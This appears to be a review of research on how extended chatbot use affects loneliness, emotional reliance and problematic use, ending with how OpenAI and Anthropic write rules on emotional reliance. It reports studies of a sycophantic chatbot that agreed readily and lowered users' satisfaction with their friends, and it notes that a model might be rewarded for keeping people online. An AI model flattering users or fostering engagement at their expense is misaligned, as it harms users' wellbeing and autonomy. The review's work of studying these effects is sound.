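In the revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report as their main result that they detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on the four outcomes, even though both people and ChatGPT talked differently across the groups.

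In the first version, dated March 2025, Fang and colleagues had reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent, and showed less problematic use, than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. They also reported that these advantages faded with longer daily use, especially for the neutral voice, and that people in the personal group were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those in the open-ended group. The MIT Media Lab's public summary of the project similarly links small amounts of voice use to better wellbeing and prolonged daily use to worse wellbeing, so readers may come across both versions.

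The effects in the first version were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the coefficients for the two voices were 0.03 and 0.04. They also depended on an adjustment for how long each person used ChatGPT, which is risky because the voices made people use it longer. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16. Six minutes a day was therefore above average for a text user but about average for an engaging-voice user. If lonelier people tend to talk longer, text users at six minutes would be lonelier than is typical for their group, and voice would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect.

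The same problem could have made the personal group look lonelier than the open-ended group, which talked for longer each day (6.02 minutes versus 5.12). It would not explain why the personal group looked less dependent, but the revised result is still safer to rely on.

### Why heavier use is not shown to cause harm

One finding remained after the revision. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their group. In the first version, they were lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for their earlier scores. Participants' average use ranged from about one minute to almost 28 minutes a day.

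Participants chose how long to talk, so this link is only a correlation. Loneliness may lead people to talk longer, or something else, such as losing a job during the trial, may make them both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

Adjusting for earlier scores helps, but it can't account for events during the month or fully remove initial differences, because questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly. Suppose two women both score 2.2 on the first day, but one is in an unusually cheerful mood and is normally much lonelier. She may talk to ChatGPT more than the other woman and also score higher at the end, because the second score is closer to her usual state. Dependence and problematic use were first measured after a week with the chatbot, so the adjustment also removes any change during that week.

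The random assignment allows a rough check on whether extra time is harmful in itself. The engaging voice led people to spend about 40% more time with ChatGPT than text did. If the extra minutes were harmful, the engaging-voice group should have done slightly worse, but the researchers detected no such difference. This is weak evidence, because the gap was under two minutes a day and an expressive voice might have benefits that offset some harm. It is even weaker evidence about people who talk for hours.

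### Preferences moved although loneliness did not

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed a survey question from the trial that the original analysis left out. Participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues", one of seven situations in the survey. They could tick one or more of four answers, which were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, and no preference. The researchers counted either human answer as choosing a human.

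| Conversations | Chose a chatbot, day 1 | Day 28 | Change | Chose a human, day 1 | Day 28 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% | 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% | 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% | 81.6% | −1.5 |

Shi and colleagues wrote these changes with a percent sign in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, the share of the personal group choosing a chatbot rose by 37%, and the share choosing a human fell by 12%. People could choose both, so someone who added "chatbot" and kept "human" raised the first share without lowering the second. Even after a month of personal conversations, far more people chose a human than a chatbot.

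Shi and colleagues also compared the groups with each other, which matters more than whether each group changed. After adjusting for people's initial preference for AI and for voice or text, the personal group's odds of choosing a chatbot at the end were about three times the non-personal group's, and the open-ended group's were 2.25 times. The personal group's odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times the non-personal group's. The open-ended group's decline in choosing a human did not differ significantly from the non-personal group's.

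The open-ended group is the closest to ordinary use, so its results are the most relevant to whether people drift from tasks to emotional support. Only 9.6% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group, yet its preference for AI rose almost as much. Ordinary conversation may fairly quickly lead people to see a chatbot as another place to take their problems, though they don't clearly stop turning to other people.

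The size of these changes is uncertain because the groups already differed on the first day, when 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen a chatbot, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between groups of roughly 330 people. People who disliked confiding in a machine may have been more likely to drop out if they had to do it daily. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained in the analysis. Some had withdrawn, but the researchers excluded many others for missing tasks or surveys, or for using the chatbot too little. Adjusting for people's initial preference helps correct for the first-day difference, but the people who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds.

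The researchers reasonably focused on personal issues, the situation most relevant to their question. A sceptic might still want to correct for testing all seven situations. The rise in preference for AI would remain significant after this correction, but the fall in preference for humans (p = 0.010) would not if the correction were strict.

This is consistent with the null results on loneliness and socialising. The woman with the difficult colleague might come to prefer ChatGPT for complaining about work and still have dinner with her sister every week. Shi and colleagues also did not track whom people turned to. The average dependence score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so most people scored near the bottom, and a small increase among a few of them would barely change the average.

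In the same data, people whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end. This link has the same weakness as the link with heavy use. People who are becoming more open to confiding in AI probably express more feelings, which gives ChatGPT more to validate.

### Five weeks against ordinary use

*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared assigned emotional use of AI with people's normal habits. In July and August 2024, the researchers asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about things like work stress, relationships and health. Another 60 used the internet and AI as usual. The researchers used stratified sampling to match the groups on gender, earlier AI use and mental health conditions.

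Attachment to AI rose by an average of 61% in the active group and 28% in the comparison group, a difference of 33 percentage points. These are relative changes, so they exaggerate small movements at the bottom of the five-point scale. Going from 1 to 2 is a 100% increase, while going from 4 to 5 is a 25% increase. By the end, 36 of the 89 active users agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot.

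Dependence did not rise more in the active group (the difference was −0.7 percentage points). At the end, 13 of the 89 active users and 9 of the 60 others had at least one symptom of dependence, about 15% of each group. So people can apparently grow fond of a chatbot over a few weeks without finding it hard to stop.

The attachment result is less certain than it looks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 64 points. It was also one of 20 outcomes in the main comparison, and chance alone would produce about one significant difference among that many. Ratings of the AI's empathy rose 26 points more than in the comparison group, a result with much stronger statistical support. The instructions also encouraged attachment by suggesting that people try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. And active users rated the chatbot they had been talking to, while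 the others rated AI in general, which is harder to feel attached to.

The null result on dependence isn't conclusive either. Its interval runs from about −12 to +10 points, so a moderate increase is still possible.

At the end of the trial, active users were more comfortable than the others with using AI for personal help, managing stress and talking about health, but no more comfortable with seeking companionship from it. They were also more likely to call AI a primary source of emotional support, although on average they still disagreed with this. They did not report that using AI had reduced their time with friends and family. This resembles the preference changes in the ChatGPT trial, where AI became a more acceptable source of support and people's social lives stayed much the same.

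### A month with a warmer chatbot

The trial by Kirk and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute ran with the University of Oxford, is the best test of whether an assistant's manner affects wellbeing. Warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points more on a 100-point scale than cold versions did, but this benefit shrank over the month.

The researchers found no lasting benefit. They gave people questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, then combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The effects of the warm and cold versions on emotional health differed by no more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, and their effects on social health did not clearly differ. This null result is unusually precise because the sample was large.

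People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed British politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To see which group had changed, Kirk and colleagues compared both with their separate sample of people who had only one conversation. The politics group was somewhat better off than that sample, and the emotional group was about the same. They suggest that emotional conversations may take up time that people could have spent on something more useful, rather than doing direct harm. But they did not assign people to the two samples at random, so the politics group's advantage may have another cause.

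People grew more attached to the chatbot but enjoyed it less. Their sadness that conversations were over rose by about 2 points a week, while their sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to their chatbot, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once. People also said goodbye to the coldest version quite often, so a farewell isn't a clear sign of a warm bond.

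Kirk and colleagues were most worried about people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern that researchers also see in addiction. They put 23% of participants in this category, but it depends only on whether two trends go up or down, so about a quarter of people would land there even if both trends were random noise. The differences between groups are more informative. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one. The pattern is a possible early sign of dependence, but the people who showed it may never have had any trouble stopping.

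### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues varied how readily a chatbot agreed with people about personal dilemmas. The agreeable version made people more inclined to ask AI for advice. It also seems to have lowered their satisfaction with real-world social interactions, which they rated at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among people who had the neutral version. People who had the agreeable version still spent just as much time with others.

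The proposed explanation is that the agreeable chatbot raised people's standards, making their friends seem less satisfying by comparison. Those with the neutral version felt 0.56 points more understood by the people around them than by the AI. With the agreeable version, the gap was 0.13 points. The gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers could randomise only the chatbot, not how understood people felt, so a person already unhappy with her friends might report both a smaller gap and less satisfaction.

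The effect is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. They did not find other possible harms. People with the agreeable version felt no less understood by others than people with the neutral one, showed no less intellectual humility, and did not rate themselves more highly compared with the average person. Their emotional wellbeing was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this agrees with other studies of similar length, including *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025).

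### What the comparison groups hide

| Trial | Length | People | What the comparison group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | 981 | Used ChatGPT in another mode or on other topics |
| Chandra and colleagues | 5 weeks | 149 | Used the internet and AI as usual |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | 2,028 | Talked to a colder chatbot or about politics |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | 1,364 | Talked to a neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no assigned chats |

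Everyone in the ChatGPT trial used a chatbot, so its overall averages can be misleading about the effect of using one. In the first version of the paper, both loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the month across all the groups. Suppose loneliness fell by 0.02 points but would have fallen by 0.05 without ChatGPT. The chatbot would then have made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been, even though average loneliness fell.

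A difference between two groups also doesn't show which group changed. Shi and colleagues ran two shorter experiments in which people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the chatbot group would choose a chatbot next time, compared with 45.5% of the stranger group. The chatbot group's overall preference had barely changed from about 68% beforehand, while the stranger group's had fallen from about 62%. Most of the gap seems to come from people discovering that a stranger was less judgmental than they had feared. The question was worded slightly differently before and after, so the comparison is approximate.

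Ibrahim and colleagues included a group with no assigned conversations, but they surveyed it only at the beginning and end, while they measured social satisfaction weekly in the other groups. We therefore can't tell whether the agreeable chatbot lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The researchers also didn't tell the no-chat group to avoid AI, so some of its members may have been confiding in ChatGPT during the study.

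### How much a month can detect

A null result is informative only if the trial could have found an effect of a size that matters. For two groups of *n* people each, the smallest average difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

difference = 2.8 × *σ* × √(2(1 − *r*²) / *n*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores and *r* is the correlation between people's first and last scores. In the ChatGPT trial, the standard deviation for loneliness was 0.77, and the first version's results suggest a correlation of about 0.88. With 327 people for each type of conversation, the formula gives about 0.08 points on the scale from 1 to 4. The trial would probably have detected an average change of a tenth of a point, which is far less than people's loneliness scores vary.

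But averages can hide rare harm. If one person in 200 became lonelier by a full point and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.005. A group of 327 would include one or two such people, and nobody could tell them apart from participants who had just had a bad month. At the same rate, millions of people would be affected among hundreds of millions of users.

Four weeks is also a short time for a friendship to fade or a habit to form. Some effects appear quickly and then level off, such as the shift from tool to friend that Kirk and colleagues found within a week. Others were still growing when the trial ended, including the extra reliance among people who discussed emotional topics, so the trial can't show how long that growth would have continued.

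### Paid conversations and chosen ones

People in these trials talked to a chatbot for a month because they were asked to. In the ChatGPT trial, they averaged 5.32 minutes a day, scarcely more than the minimum, and many had a set topic. Someone who opens ChatGPT after a humiliating meeting chooses when to talk, what about and for how long. Participants may also have held back. Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded theirs that research staff could read the conversations and told them not to reveal identifying information.

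Whether people want to talk to a chatbot affects how they experience its support. In the five-minute experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would prefer a chatbot or a stranger, then assigned them one at random. People who wanted the chatbot and got it gave the conversation higher ratings for empathy, enjoyment and satisfaction than people who talked to a stranger. Those who wanted a human but got the chatbot generally did not give higher ratings, although they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model judged the chatbot's replies equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference seems to come from the participants rather than the replies.

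Trials that assign use could therefore understate how much chatbots appeal to people who seek them out. They could also overstate the effect on everyone else, because they make people return daily to something they might have stopped using after two days. At the start of the ChatGPT trial, most participants would have chosen to discuss personal issues with a human, and a month of reminders gave them far more practice at confiding in AI than they would probably have sought.

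Researchers could get closer to ordinary use by randomly offering people free access to an assistant, setting no minimum use and no topics, and surveying everyone for months whether or not they used it. Because the trial would assign access rather than minutes of use, it would measure the average effect of the offer, including on people who ignored it. Those people would dilute any effect, so the trial would need many more participants than one that pays people to use the assistant. It would also have to deal with the free chatbots already available to most people who want one.

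## Following the same people for a year

Suh, Hadley and Saha followed up with participants in the five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, which compared assigned emotional use of AI with ordinary use. A year later, 114 of the 149 answered another survey. Suh and colleagues could link these responses to the same people's answers from before and just after the five weeks, but they did not have every measure from every date.

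| Measure | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives for using AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-rated dependence on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frequency of use | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a different scale |
| Loneliness | Yes | No | Yes |
| What people use AI for | No | No | Yes |
| Problematic use | No | No | Yes |

### Small changes over the year

Few people reported much problematic use. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint. Nobody averaged 4, the equivalent of agreeing somewhat with every statement. The study therefore mostly compares people who have a few problems with people who have almost none. Someone who scores 1.8 instead of 1.4 may have answered "somewhat disagree" instead of "strongly disagree" to four of the ten statements.

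On a scale from 5 to 20, self-rated dependence rose from 6.01 before the five weeks to 6.33 just after them and 6.87 a year later. The first increase could be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. Scores rose for only 41% of participants. The parts of the scale that rose over the final year were excessive use and over-reliance. Neither has to be emotional, since an accountant who can no longer write a report without Copilot might score higher on both.

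As dependence rose, participants' positive and negative attitudes towards AI both weakened. Their overall motivation to use it increased during the five weeks, then fell back almost to where it started. This loosely resembles the pattern that worried Kirk and colleagues, in which people wanted a chatbot more while liking it less, although these results are group averages and don't show that pattern in individuals. The chatbots also changed a lot over the year, so the rise in dependence may have been due to changes in the chatbots as much as changes in the people.

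The five weeks of assigned emotional use had no detectable lasting effect. Suh and colleagues compared the two original groups on eight outcomes and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Problematic use averaged 1.68 in the emotional-use group and 1.52 in the other group. But with 69 people from one group and 45 from the other, the study was likely to detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is 0.36 points of problematic use. The difference in loneliness came closest to significance. The emotional-use group was lonelier, averaging 6.38 against 5.60 on a scale from 3 to 9, and this difference would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. A large lasting effect is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

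### How motives were linked to problems

The survey covered four motives for using AI: practical (such as finding information or improving one's abilities), entertainment, social contact, and escape from stress or responsibilities. People whose overall motivation was one standard deviation above average in August 2024 scored 0.37 points higher on problematic use a year later, after adjusting for age, education and mental health. Each motive also predicted problematic use when tested separately, from 0.20 points for practical motives to 0.33 for social ones.

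Suh and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out what might connect motivation and problematic use. This method splits the link between them into a part that runs through a third variable, called the indirect effect, and a part that doesn't. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, where *a* is how much the third variable rises with motivation, and *b* is how much problematic use rises with the third variable among people with the same motivation. All the numbers below are in standard deviations.

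| Third variable | *a* | *b* | Indirect effect | Remaining link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional purposes | .58 | .55 | .32 | .22 |
| Frequency of use | .33 | .29 | .10 | .44 |

The total link is .54 in both rows. Emotional purposes account for about 60% of it and frequency for 18%. The indirect effect through emotional purposes, .32 standard deviations, is about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. When the researchers put both variables into one model, along with practical purposes and social pressure to use AI, the indirect effect through emotional purposes was still .28, while the one through frequency dropped to .05.

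People who had stronger practical motives for using AI reported more problematic use a year later, but mainly to the extent that they were also using it to manage feelings or get through difficulties. The total link between practical motives and problematic use was .30, of which .28 was indirect, through use for emotional purposes. Suh and colleagues conclude that coming to AI for practical reasons does not protect people from problematic use.

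That conclusion is reasonable, but it is easy to read too much into it. People who are keen on AI for one reason tend to be keen on it for others. Practical motives correlated at .54 with entertainment motives and .31 with social ones, so many of the "practical" users may also have wanted company from AI from the start. When the researchers put all four motives in one model, the coefficient for practical motives fell from 0.20 to 0.09, and none of the four was significant. The practical motives scale also distinguishes poorly between people, because 38% of them gave the highest possible answer to every question on it.

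### Why this is not yet evidence of drift

The researchers asked people what they used AI for only once, in August 2025, so they did not observe the "drift toward emotional use" that the paper describes. A participant who used AI to manage her feelings that month might have been doing so since before the original study began. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this and call for repeated measurements.

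The same survey also measured problematic use, so problematic use could have come before emotional use, not after it as the mediation model assumes. Suppose a man stays up until three every night coding with Claude. His work suffers, he feels awful, and he starts telling Claude about it. His problematic use came first, but he would count as evidence in the model that emotional use leads to problems. Motives were measured a year before problematic use, but nobody measured problematic use in 2024, so even motives may have "predicted" problems that people already had then.

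One of the two items on emotional purposes, using AI "to manage my feelings", is very close to the problematic-use item on relieving helplessness or anxiety. Suh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without that problematic-use item, and the indirect effects for the different motives remained between .22 and .35. The other emotional item, using AI "to overcome certain difficulties", could refer to a practical difficulty, such as a broken spreadsheet formula. But the indirect effects also held when the researchers used either emotional item alone, so neither the overlap nor the ambiguity accounts for the result.

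The comparison with frequency is not quite fair, because the study measured frequency crudely. It counted only the product each person used most often, and the highest possible answer was "multiple times per day". Someone who asks two quick questions a day therefore gets the same score as someone who chats for five hours. Crude measures tend to weaken correlations, so the study probably understates how much the amount of use matters.

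The 35 people who did not return were younger and more impulsive than those who stayed, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. They had not rated themselves as more dependent on AI in 2024, but the study lost many of the people a clinician would worry about. One of its odder findings is that older people reported more problematic use, and age was the only personal characteristic that reliably predicted it. This is weak evidence that older users are at greater risk, because the follow-up included few people under 26 and had lost many of the more impulsive participants.

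### Whether loneliness or use comes first

In the data from Suh and colleagues, problematic use in August 2025 was correlated with loneliness at that time (.29) but had almost no correlation with loneliness 14 months earlier, in June 2024 (.03). Problematic use might have made people lonelier, or something that happened during the year, such as a divorce, might have caused both. With 114 people, the true correlation with earlier loneliness could be as high as .2, in which case loneliness may have come first.

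Studies with several waves can test both directions. In simplified form, researchers fit two equations:

use next time = *a* × use now + *b* × loneliness now

loneliness next time = *c* × loneliness now + *d* × use now

Both *b* and *d* can be above zero. If *b* is, lonelier people later use chatbots more than expected from their earlier use. If *d* is, heavier users later become lonelier than expected from their earlier loneliness.

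Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, found some evidence that loneliness and social chatbot use each predict the other. They surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. They asked about using chatbots for social purposes, including conversation, company and advice on life decisions, and did not single out companion apps. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for these purposes four months later, and people who increased such use felt more isolated later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly reduce their sense of connection.

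The finding that chatbot use increases loneliness therefore depends on a single question about isolation. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that feelings of isolation change easily, while a person's sense of being socially connected is closer to a stable self-image. This may be right, but measurement error could produce the same pattern, as it could for heavy use in the ChatGPT trial. One question also measures loneliness less accurately than a longer scale. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

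In this panel, major life events such as a breakup or a move were not followed by more social use of chatbots, Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. That makes it less likely that such events explain the link between loneliness and use. Hedrih also reports that between 26% and 30% of participants used chatbots socially in each wave, and that the average frequency did not change significantly over the year. If people generally drifted towards emotional use, that average should have risen. However, some people may have started while others stopped, and only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

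A shorter study, *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026), found more favourable results. It surveyed 1,200 students in China three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third. However, they also became more anxious about social interaction, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The link between AI support and lower loneliness was significant among students who started with strong support from other people, but not among those with little. These results don't contradict Folk and Dunn's, because Hu measured how supported students felt, not how much they used AI. A student who chatted for hours without feeling supported would score low. The analysis couldn't account for similarities between classmates, which probably makes the results look more certain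 than they are.

An experiment can show the direction of cause and effect more convincingly than any of these surveys. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who stopped using AI for a while became less lonely than a control group and interacted more with others. Loneliness fell more among people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, but the reduction did not depend on their usual daily time with AI. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways unrelated to their years of use.

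The experiment removed all uses of AI, including for work. Someone who would normally ask ChatGPT how to fix a dripping tap might have asked a neighbour instead. So the result suggests that AI can displace human contact, but it doesn't show that emotional conversations are responsible.

### A year on a companion app

The most detailed evidence on how people's relationships with AI change comes from Character.AI, a companion app. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of its users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app heavily at first were more likely to use it for companionship and tell it personal things a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for how much they had done so at the start.

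Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number whose own descriptions of the relationship included companionship rose from 173 to 217, or from 52% to 66%. Suh and colleagues could not measure such a change within the same people. However, more people in this group also described several kinds of use the second time, which would raise the count for companionship even if their feelings had stayed the same. The more specific categories changed little, with the share describing a supportive companion going from 40.2% to 42.3% and the share describing a tool or assistant from 43.8% to 40.5%. The comparison also leaves out the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, a quarter of those who took part again.

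Use at the beginning had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, although the paper's subtitle says that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing. The link was indirect, through use at the second survey, when wellbeing was also measured. Zhang and colleagues propose that the app displaces human contact. Heavier users spent less time with people in person (coefficients from −.14 to −.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (.14 to .15). Multiplying these coefficients gives an indirect effect of only about −.02. The researchers asked about in-person contact only at the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. The same results could arise if people talked to Character.AI more because they had less human contact, for example after their friends moved away.

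Dropout was severe, mostly because about 60% of the original participants had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had been less happy at the start than those who didn't, and had used the app less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences statistically, but this can only partly make up for the missing people. They also argue that general assistants may take on a companion's role through repeated conversation, but their data come from people who had chosen an app that offers characters to talk to.

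### The dispute over what the scales measure

Critics of scales adapted from addiction research argue that heavy use is not a disorder unless it involves loss of control and real harm, and some of the problematic-use items that Suh and colleagues used require neither. A contented programmer might often open Claude without meaning to, spend more and more time with it and become fully absorbed. If she strongly agreed with those three statements and strongly disagreed with the other seven, she would score 2.2, higher than at least 78% of the people in the study.

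The researchers also dropped two items from the original scale, on being irritable without access and on failing to cut down, because the dependence questionnaire in the same survey had similar items. Irritability and failing to cut down are among the most direct signs of withdrawal and loss of control, so the main outcome is a weaker measure of whether people could stop. It still includes losing sleep, losing interest in other activities and carrying on despite problems.

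Young adults seem to think of dependence differently. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* covers 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who regularly used general assistants, 74 of whom considered themselves dependent. They mostly described constant use, saving effort and handing tasks over. Self-rated dependence correlated more strongly with frequency of use (.53) than with using AI to manage feelings (.35). In the follow-up by Suh and colleagues, problematic use correlated more strongly with emotional purposes (.69) than with frequency (.44). The samples and questions differ, but the results suggest that whether emotional use looks like the main warning sign depends partly on the kind of dependence measured.

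Researchers keep publishing new scales without agreeing on what they should measure. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) examined 51 publications and found that scales with similar names measure different things, from withdrawal to emotional closeness to letting AI do one's thinking. Of the 22 publications with direct evidence on people's use, none supported a firm causal conclusion. Yan proposes treating what people want from AI and how well they control their use as separate questions. Someone could then use AI for emotional reasons and keep that use under control, or use it for practical tasks and struggle to control it. One person selected and judged all the publications, so this is a useful proposal and not a tested model.

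*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second review, in which Impram, Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies to see whether people's bonds with AI meet psychologists' definition of attachment. They concluded that none of the studies established either true attachment or a distinct addiction. In attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. A woman who opens ChatGPT after every bad meeting is turning to it in distress, but she may not be doing the other three. Using a chatbot to improve one's mood is also not an addiction in itself.

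The review concludes that researchers haven't established these conditions, but it doesn't show that nobody has them. The 12 studies cover robots and older scripted chatbots as well as modern ones, and two had not been peer reviewed. The reviewers had also lost their original search records and don't claim to have found every relevant study.

Some reactions fit either label. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes the grief, anger and distress of Replika users after the company removed erotic role-play, and compares them to withdrawal. People also react this way when they lose someone they love. To tell which label fits, researchers would need to know whether users could control their use before the change.

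### A study that could answer the question

Testing the path that Suh and colleagues propose would take at least three survey waves. Researchers would measure motives in the first, then see whether people's purposes had changed by the second and whether problematic use had changed by the third. They would need to ask every question in every wave, including the ones about problematic use, to tell new problems from old ones. More frequent surveys would be better, since someone can start confiding in an assistant and stop within a few months. Participants should join soon after opening an account, before they have settled into a habit.

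With participants' permission, the researchers would link these answers to chat logs. The logs would show when personal conversations began and how long they lasted, details that people remember poorly. If someone stopped answering surveys but had agreed to keep sharing their logs, the researchers could also see whether their use had surged or ended.

The study would need a comparison group, because people's social lives change for other reasons. The Association for Psychological Science describes an analysis of audio recordings in which the number of words that Americans and others spoke per day fell by an average of 338 every year from 2005 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Researchers could ask a random half of participants to keep personal matters out of their chats for two months while continuing to use the assistant for work, and check the logs to see whether they complied. Comparing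 the two halves would be better than comparing users with people who never use AI, since those groups differ in many ways. It would also isolate the effect of the personal conversations, which a complete break from AI would not do.

In another experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, researchers randomly assigned students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A long study should therefore record whom people turned to with their last problem, as well as how many hours they spent with others. Using AI can also increase contact with other people. In a separate experiment by Dunn and colleagues, people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. The woman in the email case might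 rehearse with ChatGPT and then finally talk to her colleague.

Such a study would have to be large. Only seven of the 114 people in the follow-up scored above the midpoint for problematic use. At that rate, about 3,300 participants would have to finish the study for 200 of them to score that high. Researchers would have to start with about 4,300 people if they kept the same share as Suh and colleagues did, or nearly 9,000 if they lost the same share as Zhang and colleagues did.

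## How developers define, test and train for emotional reliance

Developers release new models every few months, so they can't wait for a study like that before deciding how an assistant should treat someone who relies on it emotionally. They write rules for the model's behaviour, test its replies against those rules, and train it to follow them more often. The published tests and training cover much less than the rules do.

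### The written rules

OpenAI's rules for its models, the Model Spec, give every instruction a level of authority in the version published on 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). Neither developers nor users can override a root-level rule. Users can switch off a user-level default by asking, and even an implied request can override a guideline, as when asking the model to talk like a pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. These levels matter for emotional reliance because the people most attached to ChatGPT may have the most reason to switch a rule off. If encouraging other friendships were only a guideline, a user could remove it by asking ChatGPT to play a jealous boyfriend. The Spec also sets red lines for all uses of the models, including a commitment not to allow their use for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Also in October 2025, OpenAI made it explicit in the Spec that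 the model should support and respect users' real-world relationships.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

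*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the Spec passage closest to emotional reliance, which is about the difference between what people want now and what they would want after some thought. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" is least useful where people most need it, but one that privately decides what someone really wants risks paternalism. The Spec gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat its guess as the user's decision. So ChatGPT could ask the woman whose colleague took credit for her work whether she will still be glad of the email tomorrow, and then write it if she says yes. By the same logic, it could ask whether she has talked to her sister, but it couldn't refuse her sympathy to get her to do so.

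Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar in substance to the old one, with the red lines unchanged. But OpenAI removed whole sections on loving humanity and being curious when it retired its "style guidance", and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do when the values conflict. Emotional reliance often produces these conflicts, since a lonely person may sincerely want more of what is isolating them.

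The new Spec also has several pages on using past chats and memories, under which the model should adapt to information about a person without overgeneralising from it. In tests by Kwok and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol brought up a simulated student's panic attacks when the student only needed to find marking criteria, which looks like the kind of overgeneralising OpenAI wants to prevent. But memory could also help a model detect that someone has raised the same worry ten evenings in a row.

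Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic's study of personal guidance adds that Claude should avoid fostering excessive engagement, and that good guidance should be honest and preserve the user's autonomy. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI mostly gives its model rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

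Rules for a model's behaviour don't bind the company that trains it. A developer could tell its model not to encourage dependence and still reward it in training for keeping people online. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec therefore also includes commitments about the company's own intentions, such as one on "non-beneficial time-on-site".

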